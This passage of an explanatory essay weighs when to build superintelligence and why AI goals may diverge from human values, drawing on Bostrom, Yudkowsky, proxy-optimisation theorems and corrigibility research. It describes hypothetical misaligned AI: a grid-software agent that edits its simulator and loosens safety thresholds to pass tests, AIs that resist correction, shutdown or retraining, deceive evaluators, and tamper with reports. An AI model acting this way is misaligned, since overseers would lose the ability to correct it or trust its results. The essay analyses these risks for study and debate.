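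The model also has a strange implication when safety research makes no progress. With *r* = 0 and any positive hazard, the best choice under the model is to launch immediately, however dangerous the AI is, because the model counts only permanent survival and a constant hazard means that humanity will eventually die out anyway. Most people also care about the centuries before extinction, and they would not accept a 99% chance of extinction tomorrow to escape a danger that would take a thousand years on average to arrive.

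Decision-makers may also act on the danger to themselves rather than the danger to humanity. A government that fears a rival might see a 1% annual chance of its own destruction, even if the annual danger to humanity is only 0.1%. By the same formula, it would launch advanced AI once the risk from AI fell to 17%, although humanity as a whole should wait until it fell to 2%. Most of the people exposed to the extra risk would live in other countries.

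### When faster technology lowers risk

The timing model holds the hazard from other technologies fixed, but that hazard changes as technology advances. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) allow for this and find that speeding up technology in general can lower total risk, even when each new technology makes the world more dangerous for a while.

In a basic model, the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. The world passes through each level of technology once, and the risk it runs there is the hazard multiplied by the time it spends there. Suppose the hazard is 0.2% a year for a century, until better technology makes the world safe. The chance of catastrophe is then about 18%. If all technology advanced twice as fast, the dangerous period would last only fifty years and the chance would fall to about 10%. The world would be safer overall, although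 people living through the faster version might see new dangers arriving sooner and conclude that the speed was a mistake.

Stopping is the worst policy in this model because it leaves the world exposed to the current dangers forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider a return to the technology of 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

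The result depends on two conditions. First, the hazard must eventually fall towards zero, quickly enough that the total over all time is finite. If it levels off at even a tiny positive value, a catastrophe is certain however fast technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect a decline because, as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they become willing to spend more on safety. The hazard rises at first and later falls, as some kinds of pollution have in industrial countries. This decline requires governments to respond fairly sensibly, and they accept that acceleration can raise the risk if policy is bad enough.

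The second condition is that the speed-up brings protective technologies forward by as much as dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate what can happen otherwise with a hazard of *A* × *x*, where *A* stands for dangerous technology and grows as (1 + *t*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Protective tools and policies shrink *x* as (1 + *t*)<sup>−2</sup>, on a schedule that nobody can speed up. If *k* = 0.5, the hazard adds up to 2 over all time, which leaves about a 14% chance of survival. If dangerous technology grows faster, with *k* = 1.5, the total is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

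Speeding up AI probably helps attackers much more than defenders, at least in biology, because defenders have much more left to build once the design work is finished.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat one-off risks separately, and the effect of speed on these risks is unclear. If developing a technology carries the same risk whenever it happens, developing it sooner doesn't change the chance of catastrophe, while never developing it avoids the risk. The first superintelligence is mainly a one-off risk, and if preparation makes it safer, developing it early increases the risk. Their result is therefore a decent argument for faster progress in general but a weak one for reaching superintelligence sooner.

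### The case for people now alive

A more direct argument for launching early is that about 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them, including ageing. Bostrom's 2026 paper makes this argument, comparing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The paper considers only the interests of people alive now.

Its most quoted number is 97%, which is roughly how high the chance of superintelligence killing everyone could be before launching it would lower people's life expectancy. People have about 40 years left to live on average, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on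 average. If launching it has probability *x* of killing everyone, expected remaining life is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, which is about 97%.

The threshold is so high mainly because 1,400 years is so long. If AI medicine added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would give a threshold of 33%.

One reader of the forum version pointed out that the arithmetic would be the same for a plan that was certain to kill 97% of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that plan appalling, even though, unlike extinction, it would leave survivors who could have children. Bostrom replied that the calculation was meant to show only when a launch raises life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. That is a fair reading of the paper, but it means the number has little direct bearing on what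 anyone should do.

The 97% figure also compares launching now with never launching, but people could wait instead. Bostrom's second model includes that option. It works much like the survival model, but uses each person's own yearly risk of death in place of humanity's. If that risk is *m*<sub>0</sub> before the launch and *m*<sub>1</sub> after a successful one, the best time to launch is when *P* has fallen to (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*). Bostrom sets *m*<sub>0</sub> at 2.5%, the constant rate that gives an average of 40 more years of life. With the same 5% rate of safety progress, the threshold is about 32%. A 20% risk is already below that, so under this model people should launch immediately, whereas under the survival model they should wait 46 years if other dangers pose a 0.1% risk a year.

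However, 2.5% is much higher than the annual death rate during a short delay would be. People mostly die when they are old, and about half of the people alive today are under 30. At 170,000 deaths a day, 62 million people die each year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. With that rate in the formula, the threshold falls to about 12%, and a 20% risk would justify waiting several years even if only people alive today count. The rate would rise slowly as today's population aged, which would shorten the justified wait somewhat but not eliminate it.

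Most of the other changes Bostrom tries move the best launch date by only a few years. For example, with a 50% initial risk that safety work lowers by 10% a year, the best wait in the basic model is 9.4 years. Valuing future years less raises that to about 11, and assuming that life after superintelligence would be twice as good then lowers it to about seven. The best date also differs between people, because someone who is old or seriously ill gains most from an early launch, while a healthy young person can wait for a safer one.

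The case for hurrying would be weaker if ordinary research or more limited AI produced good treatments for ageing, because fewer people would die during a delay. Bostrom agrees that this would justify waiting longer, and has said that even his approach would favour a much slower pace if people were safe both individually and collectively.

### Moving fast and then pausing

Bostrom summarizes his practical suggestion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would move quickly until they could build a superintelligence, then pause before deploying it fully. He expects researchers to learn much more from the actual system than from its weaker predecessors. Suppose, for illustration, that safety research lowers the risk by 5% a year before the system exists, but a year of work on the finished system would halve it. Halving the risk beforehand would take about 14 years.

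He expects these gains to come very quickly for weeks or months, more slowly for about another year, and then to tail off. In many of his scenarios, the best pause therefore lasts from a few months to a few years. Sometimes the best strategy in the model even includes speeding up the earlier work to reach this productive period sooner.

The weak point is that developers would have to stop just when they have the most to lose by stopping. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead taking extra precautions, because that requires no new government powers. But he describes current leads as a few months at most. A company three months ahead can pause for three months, and after that it needs its rivals to agree to pause too.

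The plan also depends on good tests. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 30% of the time, so repeated testing gradually reveals which systems are very dangerous. But a misaligned AI that recognised the tests might pass them all.

Pausing late is also dangerous, because the world would by then contain AI systems that are almost superintelligent. Bostrom worries that these might spread biological weapons or help to start a major war, which is one of his reasons for keeping the pause short. In the survival model, too, more danger during the pause strengthens the case for launching. If the hazard from other sources rose from 0.1% to 1% a year during the pause, the highest AI risk at which it makes sense to launch would rise from 2% to 17%.

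Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once it ends. Enforcement could require a dangerous amount of central control, and a temporary pause could become permanent. These concerns are reasonable, but one reader replied that several of them describe a pause that fails, which doesn't show that racing ahead would have been safer.

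### What changes when future generations count

The most common criticism of the paper is that it leaves out future generations. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was shocked by it, partly because Bostrom's earlier work had done so much to persuade people that the far future matters. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accepts that Bostrom openly sets future generations aside for later work. But he thinks Bostrom is still responsible for choosing which half of the analysis to publish first, since policymakers might act on it before the other half exists. Bostrom warned on the forum that the analysis including future generations "might never get done".

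Future generations change the answer because extinction would prevent all of their lives, while a delay mostly affects people alive now. If future lives count equally and there could be very many of them, the aim is close to maximising the chance that humanity survives, so the survival model is the right one to use. With a 20% initial risk, 5% yearly progress and other dangers at 0.1% a year, that again means waiting 46 years.

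Even a modest concern for future generations makes a large difference to when AI should be launched. One of Bostrom's readers reran his model with a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year. Launching after about eight months was best for people now alive, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, leaving about a thousand years, they could wait 11 years. By Bostrom's formula, this would cut the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%.

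Clancy finds something similar for science as a whole. If extinction is left out, the benefits of faster science for health and income outweigh the forecast harms from biotechnology. When the specialists' forecasts of extinction are included, faster science does more harm than good in one version of his model if the long-term future is worth more than about 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth vastly more for faster science to be harmful on balance.

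In reply to readers, Bostrom said that he doesn't regard the interests of existing people as the whole of ethics and that it can help to study one part at a time. He also argued that governments give little weight to people who might exist thousands of years from now. That is probably true, but people can object to extinction without caring about the distant future. Many people alive today want their children to have children, or want the world to continue after them. Bostrom considers concern for relatives. He suggests that people's wish for a safer, later launch for their children roughly cancels out their wish for an earlier one for their parents, but this leaves out concern for people who aren't born yet.

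Häggström also doubts that people want to maximise their life expectancy. He suspects that most would refuse the chance to live to 1,000 if it came with even a 1% risk of AI killing everyone in 2030. He gives no survey evidence, but the claim is plausible, and Bostrom similarly notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. However, Bostrom's adjustment for this kind of caution is fairly mild, and with a 1% risk, launching as soon as possible is still usually optimal in his main models.

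Häggström's last objection is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, but nobody has asked humanity. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. When a reader raised a similar problem, Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision and that an analysis like his can inform it. He added that the real decision would probably come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. That may be realistic, but it undermines the comparison with surgery, which is persuasive partly because the patient gets to choose.

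### The case for a ban

Yudkowsky now wants AI to come much later. He and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call for a global ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because they think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. As Bostrom summarises it, the ban would cover advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it, and research into better AI algorithms. This is a large change from 2008, when Yudkowsky thought that stopping a technology usually required unanimity that was impossible to get. But it doesn't contradict his ordering argument, which was only about an AI with good goals that could protect people from nanotechnology.

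The survival model supports a very long wait for anyone who is very pessimistic about AI risk. Suppose launching advanced AI today carries a 99% risk, safety research reduces that risk by only 1% of its remaining level each year, and other dangers carry a combined risk of 0.1% a year. Waiting about 240 years would then give humanity its best chance of survival, about 72%, compared with 1% for launching now.

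Few treaties have lasted that long. But Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, and they suggest using genetic engineering to create exceptionally intelligent people who could help make it safe. If these people raised the model's rate of progress, *r*, from 1% to 5% a year, the best wait would fall to about 78 years and the chance of survival would rise to about 91%. Yudkowsky also considered this route in 2008, but doubted that enhanced humans would arrive before AI. A ban would address that problem by giving them more time, but he also warned that they might go insane or build a dangerous AI themselves.

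Bostrom replies that if nobody builds a superintelligence, everyone dies anyway. This is a strong point if we consider only people now alive, since nearly all of them would die before a 78-year ban ended. It is much weaker if future generations also count, because humanity has always survived the deaths of individuals.

Enforcement may be a more serious difficulty. One of Bostrom's readers argued that large data centres are no harder to control than nuclear materials. That may be true while training the best models takes enormous buildings full of specialised chips, but it becomes less true as hardware gets cheaper. McAleese considers an extreme case where anyone could build a superintelligence on a personal computer. Yudkowsky and Soares's ban would delay that point by covering computing infrastructure and research on algorithms, but governments would have to monitor much more than a few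 data centres.

A ban that eventually collapsed could still have been worthwhile, depending on what people did in the meantime. Suppose the risk started at the same 99% and the ban held for 20 years before someone launched a superintelligence. If safety research had lowered the risk by 1% a year, it would still be about 81% at launch. At 5% a year, it would be about 36%. The ban's value therefore depends largely on whether safety researchers could make good progress while it stopped them from building more advanced systems to study.

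## Why might only a small share of possible AI goals be good for people?

The argument that only a small share of possible AI goals would be good for people has four premises: possible minds vary hugely, human values have many parts, strong optimisation ruins whatever parts a goal leaves out, and almost any goal gives an AI reason to gain resources and resist correction. Critics have objected to every premise, and some of their objections are good.

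### The space of possible minds

In a draft of his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) asks readers to imagine a map of all possible minds. Every human fits inside a tiny circle in one corner. A slightly larger circle holds all biological life, and the rest of the map is open to AI. He writes that two AI designs might be less similar to each other than a person is to a petunia.

People underestimate how varied AI goals could be because every powerful intelligence they have met was human, and humans are alike because of how they evolved. Suppose a complex organ needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one, independently of the others. Only 1 person in 1,024 would have the working organ, so natural selection could hardly build on it. Complex machinery in a sexually reproducing species, including the machinery behind emotions, therefore has to be nearly universal, but no similar constraint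 requires an AI to have sympathy.

Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article in an online reference work on alignment, relies on the *orthogonality thesis*, the principle that an agent can be extremely intelligent and still have almost any goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. A common objection is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and start to want it. Yudkowsky compares this to old magazine covers on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. Advanced aliens could re-engineer themselves to find soft skin attractive, but an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to want the change.

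There is a persuasive case that AIs could have a wide range of goals, of which only a small share may be good for people. We can't infer the chance of getting a good AI from that share, because nobody builds an AI by picking its goals at random.

### Values with many parts

The variety of minds would matter less if human values were simple enough for builders to write down. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that many cultures value for their own sake, including health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. According to Arbital, these don't reduce to one another. Someone who wants to make people happier might give them a little more freedom, which often helps. A powerful machine that pursued only happiness would look for something more effective, such as keeping an enormous number of brains at maximum pleasure.

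Explaining a goal to an AI in more detail helps less than one might hope. In Arbital's illustration, someone asks an AI for "worthwhile happiness", and it proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. Each time, the person rejects the proposal because of a preference that their earlier answers didn't imply, such as wanting their friends to be real.

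If value is complex, a good goal takes a long description. A further claim is that value is also *fragile*, meaning that a goal with one part missing can be worth almost nothing. Suppose the full definition of a worthwhile life takes 1,000 bytes. An AI with 950 of them might achieve none of the possible value, rather than 95% of it, if the missing bytes required someone to be conscious and experience the result. Yudkowsky's essay *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as qualities whose individual loss would destroy most of the future's expected value. Boredom matters because an AI without it might find the best possible hour and repeat it forever.

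The evidence that human values are complex is weaker than these examples suggest. One mathematical argument on Arbital is that a short formula is unlikely to capture human values because most 1,000-byte strings can't be compressed. The article puts the share that would shrink by ten bytes at under 1 in 1,024, though it is closer to one in a trillion trillion. But both figures are for strings chosen at random, and human values did not arise that way. Planetary motion also looked complicated until Newton explained it with a few simple laws. Philosophers' repeated failure to reduce all value to a single principle, such as pleasure, is better evidence.

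More importantly, the same article claims that finding the truth has a simple core and goodness does not. The abilities that evolution selected because they helped people find fruit and avoid snakes later let them discover general relativity. If values have no comparable core, an AI's abilities could carry over to new situations while its good behaviour did not. Failures would then appear mainly in situations nobody had been able to test.

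Programmers would not have to write out every value by hand. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested that an AI might learn human values by observing people and asking them questions. They also wanted it to allow for moral progress, because an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

### What strong optimisation does to the rest

Suppose two goods, *x* and *y*, share a budget of 10, and their value to people is log *x* + log *y*, using natural logarithms. Each extra unit of a good is then worth less than the one before, and the best split is 5 and 5. Now suppose an optimiser's score depends only on *x*. If it starts with 2 units of *x* and 8 of *y*, it passes through the following states:

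| *x* (the score) | *y* | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

The optimiser drives *y* towards zero, and the value falls without limit even though the score keeps rising towards 10. At first the optimiser does good, so anyone who watched only the first three units move would conclude that the score was sensible.

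*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world and want more of each, but the AI's goal includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all increase at once. If the AI settles on a final state, every attribute the goal omits ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the AI could reduce an omitted attribute further, spend the freed resources on one the goal includes, and get a higher score.

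Their main theorem gives the conditions under which that is a disaster. For any chosen level of value, however low, optimisation eventually pushes the world below it if some omitted attribute can fall far enough, and if going too far in any direction always leads to states that are either impossible or worse than the chosen level. Without the second condition, an AI could pursue some incomplete goal to the limit without such a collapse.

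The paper's example is a website that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but their ranking system optimises only the first two. The total value of all four rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens when the system optimises any other pair.

The philosopher Sven Neth's 2026 paper *Against Proxy Optimization* argues that the theorem's conditions are too weak in one way and too strong in another. They are too weak because the theorem guarantees harm only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. In his example, value is happiness plus beauty, and an optimiser that considers only happiness ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. A world that began with 3 units of each is worse off, but one that began with 2 of each is slightly better off. The conditions are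 too strong because they exclude any measure of value with a floor, even though people can clearly lose a great deal when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth's replacement, Actual Balance, is a much weaker assumption. It assumes that the world now has more than the minimum of something the goal omits, and that every possible world with only the minimum is worse than the present one. If both are true, pursuing the incomplete goal eventually makes things worse than they are today. The assumption seems hard to deny if the goal omits something like human freedom.

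These long-run results don't show how quickly the harm arrives. They also assume an AI that keeps pushing its score as high as it can. One objection, from a discussion under the Alignment Newsletter's summary of the theorem, is that this is a poor model of what AI systems will be like by default. That objection is reasonable for chatbots but weaker for agents that developers train to achieve results by whatever means work.

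### "Prevent all pandemics"

The same problem affects protective uses of AI. A pandemic requires people who can infect one another, so an AI told only to prevent all pandemics could succeed by confining everyone alone for life, or by killing everyone. If its score depended on reported cases, it could stop the reporting. A designer who thought of these failures could forbid them, but the AI might then put every biologist under permanent surveillance.

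*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a less extreme case. A coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so that its code still passes. The outage count falls while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. Designers can fix any failure they have noticed, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

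Marklund and colleagues also try to calculate how much a designer would have to specify. Their theorem gives a lower bound:

*I* ≥ *D* / *p*

Here *I* is the number of bits of information about people's real preferences that the AI's goal must contain. *D* measures how far a safe result exceeds what an AI would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary goal, and it increases as safe outcomes become rarer. *p* is the chance that a capable AI could bring about the single outcome that is easiest to reach, averaged over the circumstances it might face. *p* matters because the best outcome may be unattainable, so the goal must also rank many alternatives.

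Suppose value runs from 0 to 1, a safe result needs an average of at least 0.5, and arbitrary goals average about 0.01. Then *D* is about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the goal needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes. That is far too long for a rule written by hand, but tiny compared with the text a language model learns from.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that a single safe outcome might take terabytes to specify, and that a designer might need millions or billions of such outcomes. Nobody has measured these quantities. The theorem assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about the others. An extended version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. This still seems too pessimistic, because learning that people hate being locked up, for example, reveals something about many futures. The theorem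 shows what the difficulty depends on, but doesn't establish that it is prohibitive.

They also prove a more hopeful result called Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, even a goal with very little information in it can do better than no optimisation, as long as the AI's capabilities are limited by the right amount. In the example of the two goods, this means the optimiser is too weak to go far beyond 5. In their model, the danger comes from competence, because a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal rearranges the world, while an untrained one just falls over.

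The argument that only a small share of possible goals would be good for people applies only to goals defined by outcomes. An AI that learns to copy what people do has less room for bizarre solutions, but it also can't easily do things that nobody knows how to do, which is much of what people want from a superintelligence.

### Why most goals make power useful

Extra money, computing power and energy would help an AI cure a disease or make paperclips, and it would fail at either goal if someone switched it off. AIs with very different goals may therefore all seek resources and resist being shut down. Stephen Omohundro described these tendencies in 2008 as basic AI drives, and Bostrom later called the pattern *instrumental convergence*. It explains why a bad goal might be catastrophic and not merely useless. People normally replace software that does the wrong thing, but a capable AI would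 have a reason to stop them. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that it might also behave well until it was too powerful to stop.

Training could make this worse by directly rewarding the means to a goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an AI whose score gives a little credit for a useful intermediate step. Suppose reaching the real goal earns 100 points but is followed by about 1,000 steps that earn nothing. That averages about 0.1 points per step, while staying at the intermediate step earns 5 points per step, so the AI scores far higher by never finishing. Similarly, an AI that got a small reward for raising vaccine funds might raise funds forever.

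The argument is strongest for open-ended goals. An AI whose only task is to design one vaccine by Friday has little use for a continent's electricity supply, and trying to seize it would probably interfere with the task.

Even an AI that searches very hard for high-scoring plans might not scheme. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) imagine a hospital planning system that generates many plans and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, according to a model trained on past medical plans. They expect a more powerful search to find plans that fool the model, such as constantly cleaning the operating room and never operating, rather than plans to blackmail the hospital's managers. This is a good reason not to assume that an AI will seek power just because it optimises a score internally. But the patients still don't get their operations,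 so the example also illustrates how optimising a score can ruin what the score leaves out.

### Which goals training finds

Belrose and Pope mainly criticize an argument set out by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. According to this argument, many more possible goals would lead an AI to deceive its trainers than to be honest with them, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a deceptive AI. The argument that only a small share of possible goals are good for people often has the same form, with "bad for people" in place of "deceptive".

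They reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs, even though almost every function that fits those examples gives wrong answers elsewhere. Another experiment showed that bad solutions like these do exist. Researchers deliberately searched for networks that did nearly perfectly on the training data but little better than chance on new data, and found them close to the network that ordinary training had produced, which got 98.5% of the new cases right.

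Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that one should treat possibilities as equally likely when one has no reason to favour any of them. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. The forum post *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The chance is one third if one picks the line's two ends at random, one half if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and one quarter if one picks its midpoint at random inside the circle. Similarly, the share of possible goals that are good for people has no single correct value.

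A commenter objected that good goals would be a tiny share of possible goals on almost any measure, unless someone built in a lot of specific information. The post's author replied with an example from biology. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs quite easily. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the counting argument to creationists' claim that working proteins are too rare to have evolved.

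These replies show that good goals can be rare without being hard to find through training. Picking out one possibility in a trillion takes only about 40 bits of information, and training provides far more than that. But it may not provide the information needed to single out good goals. For example, an AI that does what people want and one that does what its raters approve of behave identically until a rater makes a mistake, so no number of examples without mistakes can distinguish them.

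Addition is also a favourable case because it follows a short rule. The 992 examples cover only about one pair in 100,000, but the simplicity of the rule allowed the network to fill in the rest. If Arbital is right that values have no simple core, a network's tendency to learn simple rules might lead it to fill the gaps wrongly.

Language models make the complexity of human values a considerably smaller obstacle than it looked when Yudkowsky wrote his chapter. A model that predicts human writing has to learn how people use words such as "kind", "fair" and "betray". It may therefore already contain the complicated concepts that nobody could write down, and training might need only to connect its behaviour to them. Experiments are needed to find out how well training does this.

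An early dispute concerned the difference between understanding a concept and acting on it. In his draft, Yudkowsky criticised a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to build a superintelligence that learns to recognise human happiness from signs such as smiles, and asked whether the galaxy would end up covered in tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this contradictory, because an AI clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human face.

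Hibbard was right that AI could learn to tell the difference, which has since become easy for it. But an AI could know the difference and still make the pictures if its training had led it to value them. By then he had also changed his design so that people's expressions of agreement would teach the system to recognise happiness, and recognised happiness would shape its behaviour. This resembles how companies now train models on human feedback, and it is a better plan than rewarding smiles, but a powerful optimiser might still exploit the learned score.

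Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that AI systems built with anything like current methods will have preferences very different from human ones, and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. They compare training to natural selection, which favoured people who had more descendants but produced people who use contraception. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical response, argues that the book relies on metaphor and offers no theory that data could refute.

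That complaint is partly fair. The comparison with evolution shows that a process can select for one thing and produce minds that want another, but it gives little idea of how often this happens or how much the two will differ. Natural selection also had no aim, and nothing checked the motives it produced, whereas AI developers can test their models, change the training data and start again. Those advantages are large, but they depend on the tests revealing what a model would do once it had real power.

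### Whether a near miss is fatal

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that small errors in an AI's values would be catastrophic. She argues that examples meant to show that value is fragile usually leave out a whole component, such as boredom or consciousness, whereas an AI that learned from a lot of data would be more likely to get every component slightly wrong. Similarly, she points out, a human face looks terrible without a nose, but programs that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave the nose out.

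The two-goods case supports her. Suppose the optimiser's score includes both goods but their weights are off by 10%, so it maximises 1.1 log *x* + 0.9 log *y*. It then chooses *x* = 5.5 and *y* = 4.5, and the value falls only from 3.22 to 3.21. A somewhat wrong weight on *y* therefore does very little harm compared with giving it no weight, which is ruinous. Neth notes that the incomplete goals he studies don't include those that contain the right things but weight them wrongly.

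The comparison with faces has a weakness, however. A program that generates typical faces imitates its data, but an AI that searched for whatever scored highest on its learned idea of a face might find a strange pattern that no person would recognise as one, because searching hard for high scores tends to turn up cases where the score is wrong. Grace's argument is much stronger if the errors are small everywhere than if they are small only in situations that resemble the training data. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, think existing work already answers her objections or a slightly different version of the risk argument avoids them. They also think current alignment techniques are probably insufficient.

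An AI that makes small mistakes everywhere could still do harm if it had complete power and nobody could correct it. But it would be much less dangerous than the small-target argument implies, and people might well accept that risk to avoid a large risk from pandemics.

### Corrigibility as a wider target

*Corrigibility* is a disposition to accept correction, retraining or shutdown by the people responsible for a system. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2017 that it widens the range of AI goals that could turn out well for people, because a roughly corrigible AI would help people find and repair its remaining faults. Its builders could get human values partly wrong at first, as long as they got close enough for the system to improve from there.

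Suppose an AI starts with 20 serious faults, and each round of retraining introduces 3 new ones. If the AI cooperates and its overseers remove half of its existing faults every round, the number falls towards 6. If it hides its faults and the overseers find and remove only a tenth every round, the number rises towards 30. Two equally flawed systems can therefore move in opposite directions, depending on whether they cooperate. Six faults might still be too many, but the overseers could then slow the changes that introduce new ones.

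Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model offers some formal support. In one remedy, people regularly update the AI's score to cover the attributes they currently care about most. In the two-goods example, they would reward *x* while it was scarce and stop once it reached 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to steady improvement if the AI doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. People must also remain able to change the score, which is why corrigibility matters.

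Neth points out that this remedy requires measuring things that people may have left out because they couldn't measure them. He suggests the more modest rule of stopping whenever things start getting worse and looking for a better score. That is sensible advice for a city or a university department, but with a very capable AI, the first clear sign of trouble might come too late to act on.

Instrumental convergence is a more basic problem for Christiano's proposal. If almost every goal gives an AI a reason to resist correction, corrigibility has to overcome that reason. According to Arbital, complex and fragile values do make some way of recovering from errors necessary, but the AI itself would have to prefer being correctable, or it would treat its overseers' repairs as obstacles. Christiano answers that an AI trying to do what its overseers want would remain correctable because they want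 it to, so nobody would need to add corrigibility as a separate rule.

This answer is plausible for an AI that already cares about its overseers' wishes, and it makes exact values much less important. It doesn't show how close the builders have to get. A fault in an AI's willingness to report faults could prevent every other repair, including ones that would otherwise be easy, such as correcting how it understands beauty. The AI's corrigibility would also have to carry over to any successor it designs. Corrigibility, like alignment, would not stop the people who control an AI from using it to seize power.

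## What must stay the same when an AI designs its own successors?

One reason to expect an AI to keep its goals while it redesigns itself is that it would judge any change to them by the goals it already has. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a thought experiment in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he wants people to live and can foresee what he would do after taking it. His later self would be pleased with the result, but Gandhi judges the pill by the values he has now.

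*Goal preservation* means that an AI's goals pass to its modified self or its successor without important changes. Omohundro counted it among his basic AI drives, because a machine that wants paperclips will get more of them if its successor wants paperclips too. If the argument works for AIs in general, people need to succeed only once at the difficult task of giving an AI good goals, because that AI will make sure its successors share them. But an AI with bad goals would protect those just as carefully. If developers asked it to help train a better-behaved successor, it would have reason to refuse, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people.

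An AI might also prefer not to build a successor because it is unsure how to pass on its goals, just as people are now unsure how to give an AI theirs. This caution would help only if the AI could influence the decision, and a company can train a better model without the current model's approval.

### Which agents keep their goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalized Omohundro's argument mathematically and found that it holds only under certain conditions. In their model, an agent chooses an action at each step, and that action can also replace the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) or its utility function (the score it gives to each outcome) with any other. Everitt and colleagues judge the results by the utility function the agent started with.

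In one example, a very capable AI plays chess by typing its moves and receives a reward for winning. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1, so that every situation gets a perfect score. Whether the AI uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future.

A "hedonistic" agent scores each future situation with whatever utility function it will have by then. It types the command and stops trying to win at chess. At worst, its only remaining goals are to survive and to stop anyone from reversing the change. An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but predicts the future as if its own policy could never change. It scores harmless and ruinous rewrites the same, so it may happen to make either. A "realistic" agent uses its present utility function and also predicts how it would behave after the change. It doesn't type the command, because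 a version that scored every position as good enough would win fewer games.

For the realistic agent, Everitt and colleagues prove that at every later time *t*, and for every history *h* that the agent actually reaches,

*Q*<sub>1</sub>(*h*, *π*<sub>*t*</sub>(*h*)) = *Q*<sub>1</sub>(*h*, *π*<sub>1</sub>(*h*))

Here *π*<sub>1</sub> is the original policy, *π*<sub>*t*</sub> is the policy in use at time *t*, and *Q*<sub>1</sub> is the value of an action according to the original utility function. The agent may rewrite itself many times, but each version acts as well as the first would have, judged by the original utility function. Hibbard showed in 2012 that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself. The newer theorem covers every optimal policy, which is more useful for safety because it rules out bad optimal policies.

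The theorem doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the chess program to make it report false victories. It also implies that if the designers got the utility function wrong, the realistic agent will resist their attempts to fix it, for the same reason that it ignores the command.

### What small errors of judgement can do

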